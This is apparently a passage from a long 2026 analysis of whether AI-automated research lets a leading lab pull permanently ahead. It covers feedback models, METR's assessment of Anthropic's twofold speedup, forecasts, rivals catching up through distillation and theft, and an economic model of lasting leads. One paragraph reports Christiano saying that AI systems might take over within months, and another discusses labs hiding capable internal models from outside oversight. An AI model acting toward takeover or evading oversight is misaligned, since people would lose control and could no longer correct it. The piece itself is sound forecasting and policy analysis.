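Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually state this with the ratio *r* = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so the next doubling of efficiency comes sooner. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before, even if AI does all the research.

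Suppose that λ = 1 and the first doubling after full automation takes three months. The table gives the time needed for ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold gain, and how large an advantage a three-month lead gives at that point.

| *r* | Time for a thousandfold gain | Lab A's software relative to Lab B's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 74 months | 1.1 times |
| 1.0 | 30 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 19 months | 6 times |
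| 1.4 | 14 months | 19 times |
| 2.0 | 10 months | 108 times |

At the threefold yearly gain from algorithms in Forethought's paper, a thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years, so even the slow cases start out faster than that. But a small difference in *r* changes the lead greatly. Lab B ends up with software nearly as good as Lab A's if *r* is 0.8, but can't compete if *r* is 2 unless it can copy Lab A.

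In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson looked at estimates of *r* from branches of computing with long records of both research effort and software performance. The estimates are about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Eth and Davidson concluded that *r* could well be above 1 for AI research as a whole. In a later paper with Tom Houlden, Davidson used a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. He thought it about 60% likely that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% likely that it would fit in more than ten years of progress.

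At the low end of the range from 0.4 to 3.6, the feedback loop dies out, while at the high end it makes a three-month lead overwhelming. The historical data can't narrow this range much, because they describe human researchers at a time when the number of researchers and their supply of chips were growing together. *r* would also change over time. As software approached the physical limit of what a chip can do, there would be little left to discover, and *r* would eventually fall below 1.

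### Whether experiments would hold research back

The equation accounts for the thinking in research but not for the chips needed to run experiments. Researchers test their ideas by training models, so a lab with a thousand times as many AI researchers and no extra chips might just have a long queue of experiments waiting to run.

How badly this would slow the lab depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how well more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. Let *L* be the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and *K* the compute available for experiments. With equal weights on the two, effective research input is

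*R* = [½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *K*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If σ is above 1, clever researchers can largely do without experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarce input caps progress. The table shows what happens when *L* rises a thousandfold and *K* stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in effective research input |
| --- | --- |
| 2.6 | About 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
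| Close to 0 | Almost none |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got about 2.6 when they counted compute in the ordinary way, but roughly zero when they counted how many experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models.

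The two results differ because frontier models have grown along with the labs' computing power. A lab with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a fixed size, but no more experiments at the frontier if frontier models have also become ten times as large. So the answer depends on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Where they do, AI researchers can learn a great deal with little computing power. But some improvements appear only at full scale, and the lab has to wait until it has enough chips to test those.

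Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other exploratory work rather than on the final training runs of the models it released. Labs evidently think experiments are worth paying for, but their spending doesn't show how much progress would slow with fewer of them. Whitfill and Anson Ho of Epoch AI have since argued that the debate needs experimental evidence. For example, a lab could give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they achieve.

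A lab can get more from a fixed stock of chips by choosing better experiments, a skill AI forecasters call research taste. If half the experiments one lab's AI picks are useful, and only a tenth of another's are, the first lab gets five times as much from the same chips. But even a lab with perfect taste must still run the useful experiments, and a two-month training run delays any work that depends on its result.

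A tight bottleneck would help Lab B. If a thousandfold increase in AI labour only doubles the pace of progress, effective compute in the example doubles every three months, so Lab A's three-month lead gives it twice as much effective compute as Lab B. Lab B has as many chips as Lab A, so it would reach the same ceiling three months later.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, almost all the evidence on how far AI speeds up AI research came from the labs. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, has now examined one lab, Anthropic, from inside. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with access to training data, forecasts and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds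 that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where a computer can usually check the answer. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The estimate depends a good deal on which models it includes.

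| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Anthropic's figure on releasing Haiku 5.5, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Models from all developers together | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

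According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The 1.4 doesn't measure the speed of Anthropic's rivals, because the pooled figure includes Anthropic. Nobody has published a comparable inspection of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The evidence therefore shows that one lab is speeding up, but gives almost no indication of whether its lead in time is growing.

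Whether Anthropic's progress appears to have sped up depends heavily on its unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that without models like these, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. METR's own tests, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), cannot fill that gap because they cover only public models. Outsiders who try to measure Lab A's lead from the products it sells will get an out-of-date measurement.

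METR is confident that more computing power for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their research and does not yet do it alone. There were signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

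This means METR's result cannot show that *r* is above 1. A lab that gives AI a growing share of its work will speed up whatever the value of *r*, just as a factory does while it installs machines. The feedback equation describes what happens once the lab has no more work to hand over, and the acceleration could still fade at that point.

METR looked for signs that algorithms, data, training compute or experimental compute would run short, and found nothing that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. A doubling of the pace would be hard to explain if experiments were already a tight constraint, so this is some evidence against the lowest estimates of σ. But METR has little confidence in the finding. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version.

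Those removals are the main obstacle to checking the work. Anthropic had the right to cut non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "AI is speeding up our research, but it's hard to say exactly how much," he wrote. He defended the cuts by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. If he is right, Anthropic has methods that would help a rival catch up, so its lead depends partly on keeping them secret.

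Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who complained that the assessment "is missing too much". Other critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and fast progress is good news for investors. This means readers have to trust METR's judgement on a question where METR says its staff disagreed. None of this suggests that METR got its numbers wrong.

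METR lists reasons the assessment could be wrong in either direction. The benchmark index favours tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any progress compared with it look faster. In the other direction, some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's practical effects.

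### What the labs measure themselves

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures than METR. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had said about half that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

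METR has good reason to be cautious about self-reports. In an experiment in the spring of 2025, it recruited 16 experienced developers and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 of their own coding tasks. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% more productive, when they had actually taken 19% longer with it. The tools are far better now, so the slowdown itself is out of date, but people probably still have difficulty judging their own speed.

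Still, a twelvefold gain for individuals could mean only a doubling for the lab. If AI makes 55% of a project 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other 45%, the whole project takes about half as long. That 45% might consist of waiting for experiments, agreeing what to try next, or checking what the AI has done.

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude leads some tasks that people would not have spent time on, so research may not speed up as much as the share rises. OpenAI has not published a comparable share. The Indian Express reports that it aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028.

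A lab's public figure can also differ from what it believes in private. In the published version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the confidential version gave a central estimate of just under 2x. In that version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97x from one of the indicators.

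The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research, and crossing it is supposed to trigger stronger precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July carried little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Earlier, in May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

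### Forecasts after the METR report

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had been changing its forecasts all year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a lab would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. One reason for the change was that the length of coding task AI could complete seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as the group had previously assumed. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes.

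The METR report moved their forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless the labs deliberately slow down. At that point, a lab would rather have its AI researchers without people than the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of reaching this point before 2029 at only 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

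Their reasoning starts from an estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts Anthropic five months ahead of the fictional lab in *AI 2027*. A rough check gives the same figure. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and the same calculation then gives 1.2 or 2.6.

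For overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast, researchers' output would have to rise more than 1.7-fold, because part of that progress comes from bigger training runs, where METR found no acceleration. In Forethought's paper, chips contribute 4.5-fold progress a year and algorithms threefold. At those rates, algorithms would have to improve about 2.7 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If experiments limit research at all, researchers' output would have to rise by more than 2.7-fold.

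Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
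| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |

They also cite a simple model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, provided that software alone can sustain an explosion.

The methods agree more closely than the evidence warrants. Most of them draw on figures from METR or Anthropic, so a mistake in those would move several dates together. The February 2027 date is the least reliable. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, so the forecasters kept only its most unusual runs. They recognise the problem, and when they also required the model to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, it predicted a later date. A failure this bad may come from the model's structure, and selecting the runs that fit won't correct that.

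Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz thinks people were too surprised, since the labs had already said much the same about themselves. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some forecasters now treat a possibility as the main scenario. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

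According to Mowshowitz's summary of Christiano's November interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano predicted very rapid progress and said AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until security and alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, are in much better shape. Christiano now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

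Mother Jones reports that even most people who fear AI takeover expect the extreme risks to be a few years away. It also notes that this circle is small. Christiano and Cotra are married to each other, and Cotra works for the organisation whose report set off the new forecasts. Their warnings and the AI Futures dates therefore do not independently confirm one another.

A takeover in 2027 would also fit badly with Christiano's 2018 view, in which the world economy would first double over four years. That requires growth of about 19% a year, and nothing like that has begun. One possible explanation for the mismatch is that labs use their best models for their own research months before selling them. AI could then transform AI research while its effect on world output was still small, and rivals would have less warning than Christiano once expected.

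## Measuring how quickly rivals catch up

Lab A's advantage in the fast phase lasts only until Lab B follows. Lab B can make the same discoveries itself, read about them, hire someone who knows them, or train its own model on the outputs of Lab A's model. It could also obtain Lab A's model weights (the trained parameters), or wait until somebody releases a similar model openly.

### How a lead leaks away

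Rival labs often discover the same things because their researchers read the same papers and run similar experiments. A shortage of chips can push a lab towards efficient methods, and DeepSeek has found several. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that independent discovery probably favours the labs with the most compute, since they can test more ideas. Google and OpenAI developed the modern language model, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models. Lab B has as many chips as Lab A, so it is better placed to make the same discoveries than the Chinese labs the paper mainly covers.

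Copying a method is usually quicker than discovering it, even when its inventor publishes little. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less compute. They knew by then that it could be done, so they put their effort into it. A lab that copies a method still has to train a model, and if that takes three months, the leader has three more months to move ahead.

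Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, but nobody has measured how many months one move adds to or takes off a lab's lead. Researchers move from rivals to leading labs as well as the other way. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the richer labs can hire from the poorer ones.

Of the channels through which rivals catch up, distillation most clearly favours the follower. Epoch AI estimates that someone could distil DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens of its output, and that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. The copies are good but weaker than the original. On a maths competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters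 scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes a lab's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it.

Stealing the weights would give a rival the model without having to train it. The best-known loss of weights so far was a leak in March 2023, when someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. OpenAI already had better models, so the leak did not change who was ahead. Theft from Lab A would matter far more, because Lab B has the chips to run a stolen superintelligence and could use it to develop the next one.

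An open-weight release helps every follower at once. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a home computer match the frontier within about a year. How much this helps followers depends on what companies decide to release. Baidu switched to open releases after R1, while Meta has gone back and forth on them.

### How long leads have lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

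A lab can lead for longer than any one of its models, because it may replace its own record holder. Models hold the record only briefly partly because labs now release them more often. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the average interval between releases for OpenAI and Anthropic at 51 days since late 2025, compared with 213 days in the first years of large language models.

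Even so, the top labs are close together. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra equalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported. On a different combined score, published by the company Artificial Analysis, Fable led Astra by three points and Google's Gemini 4 Neon by four.

Open models take longer to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long they took to match the model that opened each new era of AI: about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for the first reasoning model, and 4.8 to 6 months for the first good agents. This trend has only three points, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks. They also say they still prefer Fable 5 for their own work, although Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, scores higher on their tests.

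A gap between labs can be measured in two ways, because the leader has usually moved on by the time a follower matches its model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) separates the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from the forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). The backward-looking gap was about five months when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, but scaling01 expected Chinese labs to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April announcement. Lab A's rivals face the forward-looking gap, which is harder to measure because it is a forecast.

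CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, and AISI, its British counterpart, also test the models. All the lags in this table are historical.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models since January | 4 months |
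| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking tasks | 6–7 months |

The choice of test explains much of the variation. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro two months behind. CAISI included tests that developers had not seen and put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models* also compares public with private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which makes the gap look larger.

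A model can also catch up at one kind of work but not another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at designing web pages. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it in an average of 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the pattern.

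The gap seems to have widened this autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Part of that difference arises because the index now includes tests on which Chinese models do worse. Tom's Hardware says the lag, estimated in September at three to six months, could grow to nine if American labs succeed in blocking distillation. The US government has also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed new models as a result. In mid-November Mowshowitz wrote that no open model was yet in the class of Fable, which Anthropic first released more than five months earlier.

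Some analysts, by contrast, see the gap narrowing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 3%, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic scored 83.4.

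Good models all score near the top of an easy test, so a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a maths test where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%, but only 44% on a difficult programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Across all of CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's. The evidence for a wider gap is therefore stronger than the evidence that the gap has nearly closed, though a few months of data aren't enough to tell whether the wider gap will last.

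### What DeepSeek-R1 matched, and what it cost

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, in January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first preview of o1. R1 matched o1 on several maths and programming tests, but was 12.1 points behind on a 100-point scale in a broader set of tests run by Cloutier and colleagues. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an update in May. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also finds that R1 did not fully catch up, based on a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

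It was mainly the cost, widely reported as under $6 million, that alarmed investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. The cost figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, the model it turned into R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million.

The $6 million figure covers the final training run of V3. DeepSeek said in the paper that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries, the cost of buying the chips, and the further training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. The research is probably the largest omitted cost. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so another lab could not have started from nothing and built R1 for $6 million.

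R1 was still impressively efficient. Epoch AI estimates that it took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. A year later, in January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index, nearly as high as the 150 GPT-5 had scored less than six months before. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5. If better algorithms cut the compute needed threefold a year, they would explain only about a 1.7-fold saving over that delay. The remaining factor of nearly seven has to come from copying, Moonshot's own ideas, or a benchmark score that overstates the model's ability. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune their models to particular tests.

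DeepSeek did not overtake the American labs. CAISI judged V4 Pro, its flagship of April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek is now moving its software to Huawei chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that it is struggling with the new barriers to distillation. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that even if efficient training lets a follower match the leader's model, it does not give the follower the leader's data centres or customers.

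### Why the next lead could last longer

All these measurements compare models that labs have released. If Lab A keeps its best model to itself for a while, its real lead is

public gap + time Lab A holds its model back − time Lab B holds its model back.

If Lab A waits four months to release a finished model and Lab B waits one, a public gap of three months means Lab A is really six months ahead. If both wait equally long, the public gap is correct.

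Labs already hold models back. OpenAI kept GPT-4 for 218 days after training before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and the public got a related model, Fable 5, in June. Mythos scores about 161 when converted to Epoch AI's scale, compared with about 157 for the best public model in late February. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so Anthropic's staff had a model nearly four months ahead of the best public one. Given the uncertainty in the score, the lead could be anywhere from roughly one to eight months, and the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested.

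A hidden model can now help a lab extend its lead, because today's models write most of their developers' code. GPT-4 could do little for OpenAI's research before its release. Rivals also can't distil a model they have no access to, and they can't take encouragement from its success if they don't know it exists. But hiding a model means giving up sales, which is expensive for a company like Anthropic that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

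Secrecy about methods has worked less well. Rivals quickly imitated o1, for example. Tighter security may slow rivals more. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and labs increasingly hide the reasoning their models write before answering, which is good training material. Epoch AI thinks compute matters most. It doubts that all forms of copying combined can make up for having a tenth of the compute, and it expects the labs with the most chips to gain a further advantage by running more AI researchers.

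Public benchmarks can't measure a model that nobody outside the lab can run. Outsiders could instead compare the computing power a lab controls with what its sales require. A lab that doubles its chips while its sales stay flat is either wasting them or using them internally. A sudden improvement in its small, cheap models would be another clue that it has a stronger internal model, because labs often distil small models from larger ones. scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos.

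None of these signs would reveal how capable the hidden model is. To learn that, an outsider needs access inside the lab, as METR had at Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has agreed to a limited version of such access and has begun to publish how well its base models predict text over time. A lab that wanted to conceal a breakthrough could end the access or stop publishing.

### What would keep Lab B three years behind

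Three years is more than twice the longest gap in the table. The earlier formula for converting a difference in chips into months of delay also works for effective compute. For each rate at which Lab B might improve, it gives the lead that Lab B would need three years to close if Lab A stopped improving.

| What Lab B can still do | Yearly growth in effective compute | Advantage that takes three years to close |
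| --- | --- | --- |
| Add chips and improve its methods at the recent pace | 13.5-fold | About 2,500-fold |
| Quadruple its chips each year with no better methods | 4-fold | 64-fold |
| Improve its methods with no new chips | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Make only slow progress on both | 2-fold | 8-fold |

In the fast phase described earlier, Lab A was at most eight times ahead. That lead would last three years only if Lab B could at most double its effective compute each year. Lab B might be held to that rate if its investors pulled out, Lab A outbid it for chips, or a government cut off its chip supply. Chinese labs have worked under chip restrictions since 2022 and have stayed within 14 months of the frontier, but they could learn from models that American labs were selling.

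The other possibility is an enormous advantage in software. If Lab A made its software a thousand times better before Lab B automated any research, Lab B would need about 32 months to catch up at the recent pace. Catching up would take that long only if Lab B remained unable to automate its research throughout, but in the example it was three months from doing so.

Lab A would therefore have to block every channel at once. Suppose each of the six, on its own, would take an average of 18 months to bring Lab B level, with the same chance of success every month. If they work independently, the first succeeds after an average of three months. To raise that average to three years, Lab A would have to slow each channel to an average of 18 years. This arithmetic overstates the difficulty of Lab A's task, because real channels overlap and most of them close only part of a gap. But distillation would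 be very difficult to stop while Lab A sold enough AI work to recover $100 billion, because any customer could be collecting outputs for Lab B.

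## Modelling when a temporary lead becomes lasting dominance

Lab A could lose its technical lead and still end up ahead if it had used those months to buy things that Lab B could no longer match. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published in February 2026 by the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, models how this might happen. Its competitors are two countries or blocs, so the results can't be applied to labs without changes. But the model provides a test of whether a lead will grow or fade that is simple enough to work through by hand.

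### Four gaps and how they feed one another

Sytsma measures each lead as a gap in natural logarithms, which turns ratios into differences. If the two sides are level, the gap is 0. It is 0.69 if the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 if it has a hundred times as much. There are four gaps:

- *x*, technology: how productive an hour of work is, whether a person or an AI does it
- *z*, deployment: how much AI each side sets out to use across its economy, per person
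- *h*, hardware: the chips, data centres and power available to run that AI
- *k*, capital: other productive property, such as factories and vehicles, per person

Nobody can use more AI than their hardware will run. The usable deployment gap, *e*, is therefore the smaller of *z* and *h*. The gap in income per person is

*y* = α*k* + (1 − α)(*x* + *e*),

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Each year the gaps change as follows:

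change in *x* = φ + λ₁*x* + β*e*

change in *z* = ξ + ρ*x* + λ₂*z* − τ × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

change in *h* = ψ + μ*y* + λ₃*h*

change in *k* = δ(*y* − *k*)

The last equation applies when capital adjusts slowly. If it adjusts quickly and costs both sides the same, *k* and *y* both equal *x* + *e*. The table defines the symbols, some of which had other meanings in earlier equations, and gives the range Sytsma tried for each.

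| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | How fast a technology lead fades (if negative) or feeds itself (if positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | How fast a deployment lead fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | How fast a hardware lead fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
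| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much higher income speeds up the growth of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| δ | Yearly wear on capital, which sets how fast capital follows income | 0.07 to 0.12 |
| α | Capital's share of income | 0.3 |

A head start of φ = 0.5 makes the leader's technology about 65% better than the follower's after one year. The largest head start, φ = 1 for two years, makes it about seven times better.

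The evidence behind the ranges is uneven. Sytsma based λ₂ on how quickly people took up smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% of users in four years. He based λ₃ on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres. His range for μ runs from spending 0.3% of national income on AI infrastructure, roughly today's level, to spending 10%, a wartime level. Nobody has measured β or ρ for such an economy, so he let each range from no effect to a very strong one.

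### The test for a growing lead

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, capital moves quickly, and the head start has ended. The equations for technology and deployment then reduce to

change in *x* = λ₁*x* + β*z* and change in *z* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*.

To find out where this leads, look for a pattern in which both gaps grow at the same yearly rate *s*. That requires *sx* = λ₁*x* + β*z* and *sz* = ρ*x* + λ₂*z*. Moving the λ terms to the left and multiplying the two equations together gives

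(*s* − λ₁)(*s* − λ₂) = βρ.

This quadratic has two solutions for *s*, which add up to λ₁ + λ₂ and multiply to λ₁λ₂ − βρ. The lead fades only if both are negative, so their sum must be negative and their product positive:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ.

Leads in technology and deployment must on balance fade when neither boosts the other, and that fading must be stronger than the boost each gives the other.

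In one of Sytsma's stylised cases, the "scaling wall", technical progress stalls and leads fade fast. He sets λ₁ and λ₂ to −0.25, β to 0.05 and ρ to 0.1. A technology gap of 0.1 can then sustain a deployment gap of 0.1 × 0.1/0.25 = 0.04. That deployment gap can sustain a technology gap of only 0.04 × 0.05/0.25 = 0.008, less than a tenth of the original. The lead fades because λ₁λ₂ (0.0625) is greater than βρ (0.005).

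In his "development flywheel", leads fade almost as fast, with λ₁ and λ₂ at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The same technology gap of 0.1 sustains a deployment gap of 0.45, which could sustain a technology gap of about 2. The lead grows even if AI doesn't improve itself, because λ₁λ₂ (0.04) is less than βρ (0.81).

### What scarce hardware changes

The flywheel soon runs short of chips. Its deployment gap grows by about 70% a year, and hardware can't keep up. From then on technology improves only with the AI that the leader can actually run, so *h* takes the place of *z*. Sytsma's appendix gives a new test for this case. The lead fades if

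λ₁ + λ₃ + μ < 0 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) > βμ.

The shortage must also hold deployment back faster than deployment feeds itself, which is true throughout his ranges.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital moves quickly | A lead grows if technology and deployment feed each other strongly enough | A lead grows if income buys hardware fast enough to keep widening use |
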